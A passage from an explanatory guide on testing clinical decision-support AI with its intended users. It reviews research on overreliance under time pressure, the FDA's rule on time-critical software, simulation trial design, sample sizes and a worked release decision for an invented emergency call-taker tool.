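| Study | Users | Pressure | Did the explanation vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues | Lay people | A countdown and a suggested 60 seconds per case | No, the advice always came with one |
| Haduong and Smith | Lay people | 30 seconds per case, or lost pay for mistakes | Yes: none, highlighting or text |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Pathology experts | A time limit on half the cases | No |
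| Blomberg and colleagues | Nurses and paramedics | Real emergency calls | No |
| Spillner and colleagues | Lay people | None | Yes: none, highlighting, chart or text |

None of these studies interrupted people on purpose. Only Haduong and Smith tested non-experts under a deadline with different explanations, and their participants were judging hotel reviews for small bonuses. Any conclusion about a call-taker handling a frightened caller is therefore an inference that the developers would have to test.

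### Seeing the advice first or deciding first

Swaroop and colleagues asked people to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It always named a symptom as its reason, and participants could check that reason against the rules. Prescribing the best medicine scored 1 and prescribing the second-best scored 0.5.

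In the larger of two experiments, 316 people had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as they could. Some saw a countdown for the whole session and a 60-second countdown for each alien, though they could keep working on an alien after its countdown reached zero. The table leaves out a group that received a random mixture of the three kinds of help.

| Help | Timer | Average score | Seconds per alien | Wrong or second-best advice followed |
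|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No | 66% | 86 | – |
| No AI | Yes | 51% | 44 | – |
| Advice shown at once | No | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Advice shown at once | Yes | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | No | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | Yes | 76% | 55 | 44% |

When people saw the AI's advice immediately, the timer made them significantly more likely to follow advice that was wrong or second-best. Even so, the AI seems to have helped more under time pressure. People who saw its advice immediately outscored people without AI by 23 points with a timer and by 11 points without one.

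Among people with a timer, those who answered before seeing the advice followed less of the poor advice but took 14 seconds longer per alien. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly. One reason may be that half of the poor advice still earned half marks, so following it did little to lower scores. Such partial credit has no equivalent when a call-taker leaves a critical patient in the queue because there was no warning.

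The kind of time pressure determines whether those 14 seconds are worthwhile. At the speeds in the table, someone who sees the advice at once treats about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and scores about 22 points, while someone who answers before seeing it treats about 22 and scores about 17. Showing the advice at once therefore does more good in total when there is a long queue. When there is a fixed deadline and time to spare, answering first has little downside and reduces overreliance.

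In the other experiment, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed five-minute blocks. The timer had no statistically significant effect on overreliance, perhaps because the timed blocks changed how people worked in the untimed ones. People who began without a timer sped up when one appeared and stayed fast after it was gone. Busy hours in a call centre might likewise affect how staff work in quiet ones, but a short online session cannot show how long the effect would last.

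Time pressure can reduce reliance on AI. Swaroop and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Shiye Cao and colleagues in which people always answered before seeing the AI's advice. Giving them less time to reconsider afterward usually made them rely on the advice less. Perhaps hurried people keep whichever answer they saw or gave first. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because in the alien experiment the people who answered first also followed poor advice slightly more often when there was a timer.

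### Deadlines, lost pay and the type of explanation

Haduong and Smith recruited 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People are right only about 55% of the time on this task, and the AI judged exactly half of the 24 reviews correctly. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one.

Each participant worked through eight reviews under each of three sets of rules. They earned 50 cents for each correct answer. Under the second set of rules they also lost 80 cents for each mistake, and under the third they earned the 50 cents only if they answered within 30 seconds. About a third of the participants saw no explanation. Another third saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI, and the rest read a short argument by ChatGPT for whichever answer the AI had given, right or wrong.

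The deadline slightly reduced accuracy. People took about 20 seconds per review, compared with 30 without a deadline, even though they had time to use the extra ten seconds. One participant reported simply going along with the AI on the timed reviews. If call-takers react the same way, a visible countdown could do harm even when 90 seconds is long enough.

Lost pay instead made people spend about 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's, but their accuracy hardly changed.

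Without a deadline or lost pay, people who read ChatGPT's arguments were better at adopting correct advice and at keeping their own correct answers. Either kind of pressure cancelled this benefit. Highlighting worked better with lost pay than without it, but worse with a deadline. These patterns are only suggestive, because the kind of pressure did not significantly predict either behaviour in Haduong and Smith's statistical models, though it did significantly predict accuracy. The experiment is therefore better evidence that deadlines cause mistakes than that any type of explanation still helps under a deadline.

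### Experts under pressure

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images had a time limit. The AI improved the estimates overall and reduced the harm done by the time limit, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right without the AI accepted its wrong advice. The time limit made these errors larger but not more common.

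A standard way to measure reliance on numerical advice is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

For example, an expert who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has moved halfway towards the AI's estimate, giving the advice a weight of (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved an average of about 30% of the way towards advice, and a study of general practitioners who moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's estimates of cancer risk.

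With a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate, and that its influence grew under the time limit. They interpret this as anchoring bias, which is giving too much weight to information because it came first. However, they accept that a weight of about 0.5 is generally reasonable for good, independent advice. If hurried experts make worse estimates of their own, they may even be right to lean more on the AI, so the larger errors are better evidence of harm than the greater weight on its estimate.

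More experienced experts relied on the AI less. This suggests that call-takers without clinical training would rely on a tool more, but a study of 28 specialists reading microscope images is weak evidence for that.

Copenhagen's dispatchers seem to have had the opposite problem. They did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests with the alert, and they were no faster, taking about 1.7 minutes from the start of the call with or without it. The alert came after about 1.4 minutes, so acting on it at once would have saved about 20 seconds.

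The alert may have come too late to tell dispatchers much, since many were probably close to recognising the arrest by then. They also had reason to be wary of the alerts. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that following every alert in both groups would have identified 54 more arrests over 16 months but sent 1,519 more ambulances as emergencies, or about 28 for each additional arrest. Services that miss more arrests could gain more from such alerts. Up to 25% of arrests go unrecognised in the first call, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*.

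The more recent Swedish ambulance trial had a somewhat better result. Its dispatchers were choosing among waiting patients whose calls had already been assessed, whereas the Copenhagen alert appeared during a call. That may have made the Swedish tool easier to use, but the trials differed in many other ways.

Developers therefore can't assume that time pressure will push users in one direction. Call-takers without clinical training resemble the lay people in the online experiments, who followed too much bad advice. But these call-takers would work in conditions more like Copenhagen's, where most alerts were false and staff often carried on as before.

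### Reading an explanation in 90 seconds

Spillner and colleagues asked people to predict whether university students would drop out. The analysis covers 283 people who made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then decided again. In the statistical model, the baseline time for the second decision was about 4 seconds with no explanation. The decision took 1.9 times as long with the important entries in the student's record highlighted, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a written explanation.

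All three formats contained the same information. People who saw the chart or the text took part in a later round with a different AI model, so the format may not explain all the difference. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 5.9 for text.

Suppose the call-taker tool produces its warning 60 seconds into the call, and transferring it takes 10 seconds. That leaves 20 seconds for the warning. The table applies Spillner and colleagues' times to this example, although their participants had no deadline and nobody was talking to them.

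| What the screen shows | Seconds to consider it | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| Warning alone | 4 | 16 |
| Warning with the important entries highlighted | 8 | 12 |
| Warning with a bar chart | 13 | 7 |
| Warning with a written explanation | 16 | 4 |

The call-taker needs the remaining seconds to check the explanation. Twelve seconds is enough to ask "Can she finish a sentence?" and hear the answer. If only 4 seconds remain, they can read an argument about breathlessness but have to trust it without checking.

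The timing of the warning matters just as much. If the tool took about 83 seconds on average, as Copenhagen's software did, the call-taker would have only 7 seconds left, too little time to read an explanation and transfer the call. The developers should measure this delay in the silent trial. If it is too long, an earlier but slightly less accurate estimate may help more than any change to the explanation.

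People may not read the explanation. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of the people who saw it failed to follow the instruction. All of them had already chosen the answer that the AI then suggested, so they had little reason to read further. Across all cases, people spent about half as long on the second decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

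The extra seconds people spent reading did not clearly help them tell good advice from bad. When people with no experience of AI read a written explanation and the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. These figures come from small subgroups.

### The FDA's position on time-critical software

The FDA holds that a good explanation does not exempt software for critical, time-sensitive decisions from regulation as a medical device, because health professionals making such decisions are unlikely to have time to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. The agency also says that automation bias increases in urgent situations because users cannot adequately consider other information.

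The rule is older than the current guidance, but the FDA has changed its legal basis. In 2022 it placed the rule under Criterion 3, which requires software to support or provide recommendations to a health professional. Critics objected that the law does not mention time in that criterion. In the 6 January 2026 version, the FDA moved the rule to Criterion 4, which concerns independent review. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) pointed out that some of the old wording remained under Criterion 3, and on 29 January the FDA issued a correction deleting a leftover reference.

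Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* rejects some readers' view that the move was a relaxation, and the law firm Covington also concludes that the FDA's overall approach is unchanged. The new basis is more logical, since lack of time affects whether someone can review a recommendation, not whether the software has made one.

Covington's remaining objection is that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical", which the National Law Review article warns could cover many areas of health care. The FDA's examples help only a little. An alarm for stroke or sepsis is time-critical. Software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant can escape enforcement, but software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours cannot. The FDA also counts as time-critical a tool that predicts hospital admission for heart failure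 from measurements such as daily heart rate, but does not say how soon anyone would have to act.

A more useful definition would compare how long the user has with how long intended users need to check the stated reasons, both of which developers can measure. Under that definition, a warning based on two facts that the caller can confirm might pass where a page of clinical studies would fail.

The evidence supports the FDA's concern but not such a general claim about automation bias. Swaroop and colleagues found more overreliance under time pressure in one experiment. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, experts accepted wrong advice no more often under a time limit, but they made larger errors. The Copenhagen dispatchers sometimes ignored correct alerts. Still, the FDA has good reason to be cautious, because its position leads to regulation rather than a ban, and a professional who cannot check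 a recommendation needs someone else to have checked the software.

### Remedies and what they cost

In the alien experiment, having users decide before they saw the AI's recommendation reduced overreliance but added 14 seconds per case under time pressure. Deciding first could also make users too attached to their own answers. Spillner and colleagues found that people who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to change it.

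The hypothetical call-taker might be able to decide first in less time by pressing a key for "pass on" or "wait" while the software is still calculating. No one has shown that such a quick choice helps as much as a considered one. The software should never withhold a warning because the call-taker has not pressed a key.

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes users think before they accept advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared three such designs in an experiment with no deadline. Depending on the design, users had to decide before seeing the advice, ask for it, or wait for it. Spillner and colleagues note that these designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but that participants liked them less. The designs worked best for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

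A forced wait is a poor choice for the call centre because it uses up time that call-takers are short of. Advice on request takes no time unless the call-taker asks for it, but a call-taker who hasn't noticed any danger has no reason to ask. This approach may therefore suit the second layer of the explanation better than the warning itself.

**Explanations in selected cases.** If people read explanations mainly when the tool disagrees with them, the screen could show reasons only then. For example, if call-takers had already pressed "pass on" in 80 of the 135 calls that trigger a warning, the screen would need to give reasons only in the other 55. But when the call-taker and the tool agree on a needless transfer, nothing would prompt anyone to question either judgment.

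Swaroop and colleagues looked at adapting AI assistance to the user. Under time pressure, people who tended to overrely on the AI scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw its advice immediately and 70% when they gave their own answer first. The others scored about the same either way and were faster when they saw the advice immediately. This analysis was exploratory, and the study varied when people saw the advice and its explanation together, not whether they saw an explanation.

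The puzzles also had known answers, so the researchers could tell who was overrelying. A call centre learns the outcome a day or more later and would need many wrong warnings to tell whether a given call-taker overrelies. Showing help only sometimes can also increase overreliance. Without a timer, people in the mixed group followed more of the poor advice shown immediately than people who always saw advice immediately. This effect did not appear under time pressure.

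In 2022 Hammaad Adam and colleagues gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts written summaries of calls about mental-health crises and asked whether to send medical help or the police. Without AI, their decisions showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased model recommended an action, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same model only flagged a risk of violence, without recommending an action, their decisions stayed unbiased.

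This evidence is among the most relevant to the call-taker tool because it includes non-experts and emergency decisions, but the participants were reading summaries, not handling live calls. If people can disregard a flag when the model is biased, they may also disregard it when the model is right. The Copenhagen alerts made little difference even with an instruction attached.

The model warning screen begins with "Pass this call to a nurse now." A descriptive version would begin with "High risk: about 20 in 100 calls like this are critical." The descriptive version takes about the same time to read, but the call-taker then has to work out what to do. For someone with no clinical training and a few seconds left, the recommendation is probably the better default. This is a judgment, so the developers should test both versions, including on calls where the warning is wrong.

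Gali Noti and Yiling Chen showed people advice only when the AI was more likely than they were to be right. According to Swaroop and colleagues, this improved predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. Withholding the rest of the advice takes none of the user's time and gives them fewer messages to read.

In the invented centre, the software could withhold warnings with an estimate between 10% and 15%. Suppose 45 of the 135 warnings fall in that range and 6 of them are correct. Of the remaining 90 warnings, 34 are correct, so the share of correct warnings rises from 30% to 38%. But the tool flags 34 critical patients instead of 40. If call-takers followed every warning, its net benefit would fall from about 29 to 28 patients per 1,000 calls. Withholding these warnings is worthwhile only if call-takers respond better to the remaining ones and don't take the absence of a warning as reassurance.

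**Moving explanation into training.** Call-takers can study the second layer of the explanation, which covers the tool's results and limits, before a shift, so it takes no time during a call. However, none of the five studies compared training with on-screen explanations, and call-takers cannot learn from training which facts led to a particular warning. The dispatchers in Copenhagen had instructions for responding to alerts, and Blomberg and colleagues leave open whether more training would have made them follow more of the correct ones.

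If the centre relies on training, call-takers should practise at the speed of real calls. In the alternating experiment, the slower way of working that people began with did not last through their first timed block. Call-takers should also practise without the tool. Copenhagen's software was down for about a quarter of the calls during the trial, and a call-taker who depends on its warnings would still have only 90 seconds to decide without them.

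## Testing the tool with its users before release

Developers cannot predict from published experiments how their own users will respond to a tool. They have to test it with those users, first on simulated cases and then, under supervision, on live ones.

### What a test of the model alone leaves out

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK up to two of ten medical scenarios each and asked them to imagine having the symptoms. Each person chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three groups could consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website. Doctors had decided the correct answers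 beforehand.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

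Some of the loss occurred because users left out facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, and in 16 the first message did not contain enough information to identify the condition. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words, but only one mentioned that the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o told the person who mentioned the sudden start to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

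Users also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The figures for conditions probably exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as right if it included any relevant condition, so longer lists were more likely to be counted as right. The gap for the course of action is smaller, and for Llama 3 it could be due to chance. The models date from 2024. Newer ones would probably score higher alone, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether people using them would also do better.

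Two tests without human participants did not reliably predict how people would do. The models often scored above 80% on examination questions about the same conditions, including in several cases where fewer than 20% of users answered correctly. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the user. These simulated users chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, more often than real people did. Their performance on a scenario only weakly predicted how well people chose a course of action, and it did not predict whether people named a relevant condition.

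Call-takers work through standard questions, so they have fewer chances to leave out facts than someone typing freely. The silent trial will already have shown how often facts are missing, but not whether a warning changes anyone's decision.

### Running a simulation test

For the invented call-taker tool, a simulation test could work as follows.

1. **Recruit the intended users.** These are call-takers without clinical training who have had two hours of practice with the tool. Nurses would notice mistakes that call-takers miss. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, excluded 18 papers because the participants lacked relevant knowledge, such as people without medical training assessing a breast cancer tool.
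2. **Choose real calls from the silent trial.** They should include calls on which the tool was wrong, with the explanations it would have shown. Errors that developers make up may be easier to spot than real ones.
3. **Have actors play the callers.** The actors answer only what the call-taker asks, because a written summary would hand over facts that a call-taker might never obtain.
4. **Assign call-takers at random to three arms.** One arm uses the standard questions alone, another also sees the warning without reasons, and the third sees the full warning screen.
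5. **Keep the real conditions.** Call-takers have 90 seconds, with other callers waiting and some interruptions.
6. **Write down the main comparison and the analysis before the first session.** Otherwise the developers can choose whichever comparison turns out best.

The unaided arm shows whether the tool helps at all, and the arm that sees only the warning shows what the explanation adds.

The test needs more errors than normal work would produce, because at the tool's real error rate a call-taker would meet only one missed patient in 100 calls. But too many errors would teach call-takers to ignore the tool. A session of 30 calls, which takes about 45 minutes, could contain 2 correct warnings, 4 false warnings, 2 missed patients and 22 calls where the tool correctly gives no warning. One warning in three would then be correct, close to the 30% that call-takers will see in use.

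### Reporting right and wrong outputs separately

The results in the table are invented. Each percentage is the share of calls on which call-takers made the right decision, and the second column shows how common each kind of call is in actual use.

| Kind of call | Per 1,000 calls | Unaided | Warning alone | Warning with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical, with a warning | 40 | 75% | 80% | 90% |
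| Not critical, with a false warning | 95 | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| Critical, with no warning | 10 | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Not critical, with no warning | 855 | 94% | 97% | 97% |
| All calls, weighted | 1,000 | 90.3% | 90.1% | 92.4% |

If the developers had tested equal numbers of each kind and averaged the results, call-takers would have scored 67% both unaided and with the explained warning. The tool would have looked useless. To estimate results in real use, the developers multiply each percentage by the number of such calls:

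right decisions per 1,000 calls = sum of (calls of each kind × share decided correctly)

Unaided, call-takers would pass on 33 of the 50 critical patients and make 80 unnecessary transfers. With the explained warning, they would pass on 38 and make 64, which just meets the intended-use statement's target of 5 more critical patients and no more than 30 extra calls passed on. With the warning but no explanation, they would pass on 34 and make 83, which misses the target.

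The weighted total can't replace the separate rows because it depends mostly on the 855 easy calls and hides the fact that call-takers did worse with the explained warning than without the tool whenever the tool was wrong. The separate results also let the developers recalculate the total if the error rate changes. Suppose a change in how callers describe their symptoms doubled false warnings to 190. If call-takers responded to each kind of call as they did in the test, they would make about 99 unnecessary transfers with the explained warning and 103 unaided. The tool would then prevent only about 4 unnecessary transfers per 1,000 calls instead of 16.

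These weights come from the tool's results on past cases. The developers should replace them with the rates from the silent trial and add calls for which the tool gives no estimate.

### Measuring reliance, time and confidence

The developers can calculate overreliance and underreliance from the same results.

**Overreliance** is the share of wrong outputs that users follow. In the invented test, call-takers followed 60% of false warnings when they saw the warning alone and 40% when they also saw the explanation. Unaided call-takers escalated 30% of the same calls, so the warning itself accounts for about 30 points in the first case and 10 in the second. This comparison matters even more for patients the tool missed. Call-takers with the tool left 80% of them in the queue, but 70% would have waited without it.

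**Underreliance** is the share of right outputs that users reject. Call-takers ignored 20% of right warnings without the explanation and 10% with it.

**Decision time** runs from the start of the call to the decision. The developers should report the median and the share of decisions that exceed the 90-second limit, because an average can hide the slow calls, which matter most. For example, if nine in ten decisions take 70 seconds and the tenth takes 120, the average is only 75 seconds, but one caller in ten waits too long.

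Call-takers' confidence is useful if it matches their accuracy. After each decision, they can state how likely they are to be right, from 50% to 100%. If their confidence averages 85% on false warnings but they get only 60% of those decisions right, they are overconfident by 25 percentage points. The developers should also check whether confidence is higher for right decisions than for wrong ones. A call-taker who says "80%" every time and is right 80% of the time is well calibrated on average, but a supervisor could not use those answers to decide which calls to review.

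Many researchers also ask users how much they trust a tool or how satisfied they are with it. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues say that most papers on evaluating explanations focus on understanding, trust and performance. A trust rating can't replace the measures above, because it doesn't separate trust in right advice from trust in wrong advice. For example, a call-taker who follows every warning, including the wrong ones, might rate the tool five out of five.

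Users can rate a tool highly even when they perform worse with it. In Bean and colleagues' study, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, although they had named relevant conditions less often and chosen the right course of action no more often. Developers should still ask for ratings and comments, because staff may avoid a tool they dislike and can point out a confusing screen.

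### How many call-takers the test needs

Suppose unaided call-takers make the right decision on 70% of the calls with false warnings, and the developers want to be able to detect a fall to 60% among those who see the explained warning. They accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and they want an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real fall of this size. For two independent groups, the number of decisions needed in each is:

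n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4] ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² = 353

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and the 0.84 to the 80% power. The formula assumes that every decision comes from a different person. In the test, each call-taker handles four false warnings, and someone who follows one is more likely to follow another. Four decisions by one person therefore provide less information than four by different people. The design effect corrects for this:

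design effect = 1 + (decisions per person − 1) × correlation within persons

If each person makes four decisions and the correlation between them is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3. The test then needs 353 × 1.3 = 459 decisions from 115 people in each arm. The table shows how other choices would change that number.

| Plan | People per arm |
|---|---|
| Four false warnings each, to detect a fall from 70% to 60% | 115 |
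| The same, to detect a fall from 70% to 65% | 446 |
| Twelve false warnings each, to detect a fall from 70% to 60% | 62 |
| Two main comparisons instead of one, each at the 2.5% level | 139 |

Tripling the number of false warnings each person sees cuts the number of participants needed by less than half, because each extra decision by the same person adds less information. It also makes the session longer or the tool look less reliable.

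Three arms of 115 people would require 345 call-takers, more than a single centre is likely to employ. The developers could recruit from several centres or have every call-taker work under all three conditions with different calls. The second option would need only about 80 call-takers, because comparing people with themselves removes most of the differences between individuals. But each call-taker would have to handle 90 calls, and people can carry habits from one condition into the next. The developers should vary the order of the conditions and check whether it changes the results.

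The calls are a sample too. If all 345 call-takers heard the same four false warnings, the findings would apply mainly to those four calls. The developers should draw each person's calls at random from a larger pool, such as 40 false warnings, and allow for differences between calls in the analysis. This may require more people than the formula gives.

### A diagnostic assistant in simulated consultations

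*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested software that listens to a consultation and displays possible diagnoses, brief reasons and questions to ask. Thirteen family doctors from Madrid's health service each held 20 spoken consultations with virtual patients played by GPT-4o. The researchers chose difficult cases and randomly assigned 140 consultations to be held with the software and 120 without it. The doctors gave up to three diagnoses for each patient.

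After statistical adjustment, the right diagnosis was among the doctors' three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The doctors' first diagnosis was right in 57.0% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations took 11% longer with the assistant.

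In the study, the assistant also ran in the background during unassisted consultations, so the researchers could count how often doctors made the same mistake without seeing its suggestion. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations where the suggestion was visible (57%) and 19 of 47 where it was hidden (40%). Other developers should include this comparison, because counting all 29 matches as overreliance would have exaggerated the problem.

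The published totals also allow a rough estimate of how often the first diagnosis was right, assuming that two correct diagnoses of the same patient always count as a match.

| Assistant's suggestion | Doctor right, suggestion hidden | Doctor right, suggestion visible |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Wrong | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |
| All consultations | 61 of 120 (51%) | 79 of 140 (56%) |

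The overall gain of about 5 points therefore seems to combine an 18-point gain when the assistant was right with an 18-point loss when it was wrong. These counts do not adjust for differences between doctors or cases, but the doctors' average satisfaction score of 4.46 out of 5 would not have revealed the loss.

The balance could differ in ordinary practice. The assistant was wrong in 38% of these difficult consultations and would probably be wrong less often on easier ones, but doctors need less help with those. In an exploratory analysis, doctors did about 8 points worse with the assistant on the easiest quarter of cases.

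The study's preprint, *A Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), reported a statistically significant increase in adopting wrong suggestions (P = 0.02), but the increase was not significant in the published version (P = 0.09). The estimated odds ratio rose from 1.94 to 2.08, but the final analysis had a wider margin of error. With about 50 wrong suggestions in each group, the study was too small to determine whether the increase was real.

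The study also does not show whether the assistant improves on normal practice, because the unassisted doctors could not consult guidelines, colleagues or the internet. The assistant always displayed its reasons, so the study cannot show whether they helped. The paper lists Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, among its authors' affiliations. Cusacovich and colleagues did not register the study in advance, but they published the data and code, so others can check the analysis.

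### From simulation to supervised live use

Actors and virtual patients cannot fully reproduce a frightened caller or the consequences of a mistake. If the simulation goes well, the next step is to let a few people use the tool on live cases while someone watches for harm. DECIDE-AI, a guideline that Baptiste Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, covers how to report this early stage, including who used the tool and how, what errors and safety problems occurred, how easily people learned to use it, and what the developers changed during the study.

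In the invented centre, five call-takers could use the tool for four weeks while a nurse listens to their calls and can take over at any time. If they handle 40 calls a day, they will see about 150 warnings, and about 56 of their callers will be critically ill. These are enough cases to discover that warnings arrive too late or that the screen freezes during busy hours, but too few to show that patients do better. Call-takers may be more careful when a nurse is listening, so the developers should gradually reduce supervision and check whether decisions change. The centre could pause the trial if the nurse has to step in twice because the screen led a call-taker to believe that a patient in danger was safe.

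AI Consult, the Kenyan tool, shows why good early results call for a larger trial. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) covers about 40,000 visits to Penda Health's clinics. Clinicians with access to the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. In a survey, every clinician with access said it had improved the quality of their care. These results depended on fitting the tool into the normal visit and actively encouraging clinicians to use it. OpenAI, whose model powers AI Consult, was Penda's partner in the study.

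The later randomised trial measured patient outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers, rather than individual patients, to work with or without the tool, because anything an officer learned from its advice would also affect how they treated later patients without it. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool telephoned patients after 3 and 14 days. Treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

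Adjusting for differences between clinics and officers reversed the direction of the estimate, to about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The adjustment matters because some clinics had far more patients in one group than in the other. One had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it.

Both studies can be right, because clinicians can make fewer errors without measurably changing how many patients recover within two weeks. Many patients get better despite a mistake, and others do badly for reasons outside the clinic. Alternatively, the tool may have improved the records more than the care. In the trial, officers could copy its suggestions into their notes, and the experts used those notes to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan.

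The researchers planned this trial with about 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a correlation of only about 0.006 between patients of the same officer. Even that small correlation increased the required number of patients by half. Detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients, so the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

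Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri credits AI Consult with prompting her to refer an infant whose heart defect she would otherwise have missed. A single case can show how a tool helps but not how often, and cases in which a tool wrongly reassures someone are much less likely to come to light. The trial's expert review of the tool's advice covered 1,000 red signals, so it cannot show how often a green signal was wrong. In the invented centre, the supervising nurse should therefore review calls that produced no warning as well as those that did.

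Independence is another reason to run a later trial. OpenAI provided computing credits and technical guidance for developing AI Consult but had no role in designing or analysing the randomised trial, which the Gates Foundation funded. Two of the trial's authors held stock options in Penda. Outside researchers led the trial, and six family physicians on an independent panel judged the outcomes without knowing whether each patient's officer had used the tool.

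## Deciding whether to release the tool

After months of work, the developers will want to release the tool, and almost any set of results contains something encouraging. The organisation that will use the tool should therefore decide what results would be good enough before it sees any.

### Pass marks and signatures

A pass mark is the result a tool must reach on one check. It should state the number, the cases it covers and how certain the result must be. "At least 65% of critical calls get a warning" is incomplete, because a tool could reach that figure by luck in a small test. A better version requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be at least 65%.

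Someone who will be accountable for any harm the tool causes should sign the release decision. In the invented call centre, that person is the medical director. The developers supply the evidence but have no vote. A reviewer who took no part in building or buying the tool checks the evidence and can refuse release. Only the centre's board can overrule a refusal.

The director and the reviewer have four choices.

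| Choice | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Release | The tool meets every pass mark |
| Release for fewer uses or users | The tool misses a mark only in cases that staff can recognise in advance, and meets every mark in the rest |
| Release without explanations | The explanations are untrue of the model or mislead users, but users who saw the output alone met the benefit mark |
| Refusal | None of the above applies |

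Staff must be able to recognise the excluded cases during the call. A call-taker can hear an interpreter on the line, so the centre could exclude interpreted calls. It could not exclude strokes, because the call-taker does not know which patients are having one.

### A decision record for the call-taker tool

In the user test, the warning with an explanation only just met the target of 5 more critical patients passed on, but that result used weights from past cases. The developers now have to replace those weights with figures from the silent trial, which had 35 critical patients with a warning, 9 without one and 6 with no estimate.

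Suppose call-takers respond to each kind of call as they did in the user test, and pass on 66% of the critical patients without an estimate, as they do for all critical patients now. The number they pass on is then:

with the tool: 35 × 0.90 + 9 × 0.20 + 6 × 0.66 = 37.3

without it: 35 × 0.75 + 9 × 0.30 + 6 × 0.66 = 32.9

The gain is 4.4 patients, so the tool fails. The record below uses these invented results.

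| Check | Pass mark | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical live calls with a warning | At least 65%, at the low end of the confidence interval | 280 of 400 (65.5% to 74.5%) | Yes |
| Live warnings that are right | At least 25% | 29% | Yes |
| Stated reasons true of the model | No failures in 300 warnings | No failures | Yes |
| Decisions made within 90 seconds | At least 95% | 96% | Yes |
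| Critical patients passed on, against the standard questions | Best estimate at least 5 more per 1,000 calls | 4.4 more | **No** |
| All calls passed on, against the standard questions | At most 30 more per 1,000 calls | 10 fewer | Yes |
| Explained warning against warning alone | More critical patients, no more unnecessary transfers | 3.5 more patients, 17 fewer transfers | Yes |

| Entry | Decision |
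|---|---|
| Tool | Version 1.0, for adult callers to this centre |
| Decision | No general release. Five call-takers may use the tool while a nurse listens and can take over |
| Excluded | Calls through an interpreter, because the silent trial included only about 20 critical ones |
| Changes required | Ask for the patient's age first, so that fewer calls have no estimate. Lower the warning threshold |
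| Tests required | A silent trial on new calls, the check of stated reasons, and the user test |
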